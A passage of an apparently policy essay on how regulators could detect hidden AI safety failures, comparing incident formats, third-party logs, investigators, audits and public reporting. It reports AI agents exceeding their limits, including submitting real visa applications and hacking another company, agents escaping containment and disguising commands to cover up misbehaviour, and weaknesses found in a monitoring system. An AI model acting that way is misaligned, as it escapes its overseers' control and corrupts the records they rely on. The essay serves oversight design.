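The premise is only that companies sometimes conceal safety evidence, and the cases establish that. This justifies some way of checking, just as a bank audits its branches without suspecting every manager of theft. How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how common concealment is, which the cases do not show.

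### Whether AI developers have the same motives

AI developers stand to lose customers, lawsuits and investors if they disclose a serious failure, much as carmakers do. Yet some have published embarrassing information about themselves. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent example. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

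OpenAI's public report on the Hugging Face attack was 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company has also endorsed a federal bill that would require outside reviews of AI models (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

These differences from Takata are real, but they are weaker evidence of candour than they first appear. The visa applications were on a government website, where officials might have found them, and OpenAI gave its account after the victim had announced the break-in. Anthropic's admission that it had left its biological weapons filters off for contractors is better evidence, because outsiders would probably never have found out. Supporting a law that binds every developer also puts a company at less of a disadvantage than disclosing its failures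 alone, because its rivals would have to disclose theirs too.

Competition may give AI developers additional reasons to stay silent. A company could lose its lead over rivals if its report led a government to halt a training run. Developers also have legitimate secrets about how they train models, and redacting one can hide an embarrassing fact in the same sentence. But some people who run these companies say publicly that they fear the technology. Their fear gives them a reason to publish warnings, and Guidant's managers had no such reason. It is unclear from the public evidence which motives are stronger.

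Voluntary access affects the outside evaluators as well. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced their judgement when drafting and redacting. They stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider whether the company would invite one back.

### Running the model again

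Independent sources such as health plans and joint registries worked because someone other than the manufacturer had already recorded the harm. AI has some equivalents. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) mentions researchers who study conversations donated by users. But nobody outside a company can donate the transcripts of its internal agents. The blog post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls it "highly fortunate" that OpenAI's agents attacked another company, because otherwise nobody would know about OpenAI's internal failures. That may be too strong, since an employee could have come forward, but regulators cannot rely on attacks on other companies to reveal such failures.

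AI does have one advantage over older products, which is that investigators can repeat tests on the same model. Test-firing an airbag inflator destroys it, but running a stored model leaves it intact. Investigators can give the model the same task thousands of times, as may be necessary to catch a rare fault, then change one instruction and see whether the fault still occurs.

To do this, investigators need the right model, the tools it was using and, in a case like the Hugging Face attack, other agents for it to interact with. According to The Decoder's article, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Investigators might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that this could take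 weeks or months.

Wijk and colleagues could not do most of it, partly because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the best evidence about the model's behaviour still existed and nobody was using it. The fourth premise is therefore true at present, largely because of who has access. Regulators could change that by requiring developers to preserve a model after a serious incident and let investigators run it in a secure facility.

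### Objections to wider access

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and many would not want a regulator to read what they wrote. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual requests to a model raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs. Regulators can avoid much of the problem by starting with records of internal training and testing, which contain few users' conversations. To study public use, they could send questions to the developer's computers and receive only totals, as the FDA does with insurers through Sentinel. Stein and colleagues also suggest anonymising the data or asking users for consent. Investigators will occasionally need a particular person's conversation, and a court can decide whether they should have it.

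Trade secrets are a narrower problem. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive records on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety when governments have promised companies full confidentiality. A better rule would protect the training method but not the number of incidents. Guidant's count of ten short circuits, for example, deserved no protection.

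Findings could also help attackers or rivals. A detailed account of how agents escaped would be useful to anyone trying to make another model do the same, and information held by evaluators can be stolen. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These risks are good reasons to delay publication until the developer has fixed the weakness and to leave the most dangerous files with the developer, but much weaker reasons to keep the facts from a regulator, who can read them at the developer's office.

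The hardest objection to answer is that regulators don't have the staff. Few officials could interpret a million-word transcript, and the specialists who read OpenAI's had to leave most of the work to an AI model that made mistakes. Small teams can still find a lot. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and they found several new weaknesses. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so much of the expertise exists, but outside government. An agency could hire such groups while it trained its own people, but it would still need enough knowledgeable staff to judge the contractors' work.

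Developers might respond by monitoring their models less, so that they have less to hand over. The GovAI brief recommends specifying which records developers must preserve and testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. A preservation rule would let others review a company's alerts later, though it would not make the company review them itself.

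### Five proposals and one hidden failure

The main proposals address different weaknesses in the evidence.

A standard incident format would make reports comparable. After the visa episode, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it asked a senior defence official to design a reporting process. Hoefer adds that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. If OpenAI had recorded a date, a description and a severity for each loss of control, California could have quickly checked why the company's public count was lower than the one it gave investigators. But people first have to agree on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses,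 events that could have caused harm but didn't.

Logs held by a third party would stop a developer from deleting or editing the only copy. Ansari discusses a proposal to have the cloud companies that rent computers to developers keep records. This would work less well for a developer that owns its data centres. Ansari also reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and found that companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of them, but these tools are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates.

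Independent investigators would choose their own questions. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and can subpoena evidence. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that their proposal would let the body investigate only after a clear trigger, limit each investigation to the incident that prompted it, and protect some confidential information by law. Accident investigation boards have a good record in transport, though Stein and colleagues note that they have sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries.

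Audits can take place before an accident. Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to check developers' safety claims using non-public information, and to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. Because auditors also need protection from the companies that pay them, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. METR's pilot risk assessment addressed one of these concerns by not letting the companies veto publication, but METR said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

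An adverse-event system open to users would collect reports of harms that developers miss or ignore. Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse-event reporting partly because existing agencies could act on the reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, and cited a survey that found only two organisations actively collecting AI incident reports from the public. Databases built from news coverage are no substitute, because they include only incidents that have already become news. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is an entry in one such database.

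To compare the proposals, suppose a developer's agents escape during training and store files on a university's server for three weeks. The university has plenty of space and doesn't notice. The developer's monitoring software raises 2,000 alerts during those weeks, 40 of them about the university. Staff open one of the 40, mistake it for a software fault and close it. In a second version, a manager understands the alert and decides to tell nobody.

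| Proposal | If staff misread the alert | If a manager hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard incident format | Nothing, because nobody thinks there is an incident to report | Nothing, unless the manager signs a false report that somebody later disproves |
| Logs held by a cloud company | Traffic to the university, if anybody looks | The same, and the manager cannot delete it |
| Independent investigators | Nothing until something triggers an investigation | Nothing until somebody talks |
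| Audit of 50 random alerts | About a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40 | Less, if the manager can remove alerts before the auditor arrives |
| Reporting system open to anyone | Nothing unless the university notices | Possibly a report from an employee |

None of the five would reliably expose the failure alone. The audit does best in the first version, and checking 150 alerts instead of 50 would raise the chance to about 96 percent. The auditor would still have to recognise the alert as important, which the developer's staff failed to do.

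The proposals are more useful together. An auditor who compared the cloud company's traffic records with the developer's incident list would find three weeks of unexplained connections to a university. NHTSA discovered Honda's missing reports through a similar comparison. That mismatch could trigger an investigation, in which investigators could read the transcripts, rerun the model and find out whether the manager knew. They could not open the case if the law only let them investigate incidents that had injured someone.

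Keeping a copy of the logs elsewhere also protects against tampering by the agents themselves. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained commands that agents had disguised, mostly as small tests. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. An honest developer could therefore unknowingly give investigators a false record. Investigators could check that record against a second copy that neither the developer's staff nor its agents could alter.
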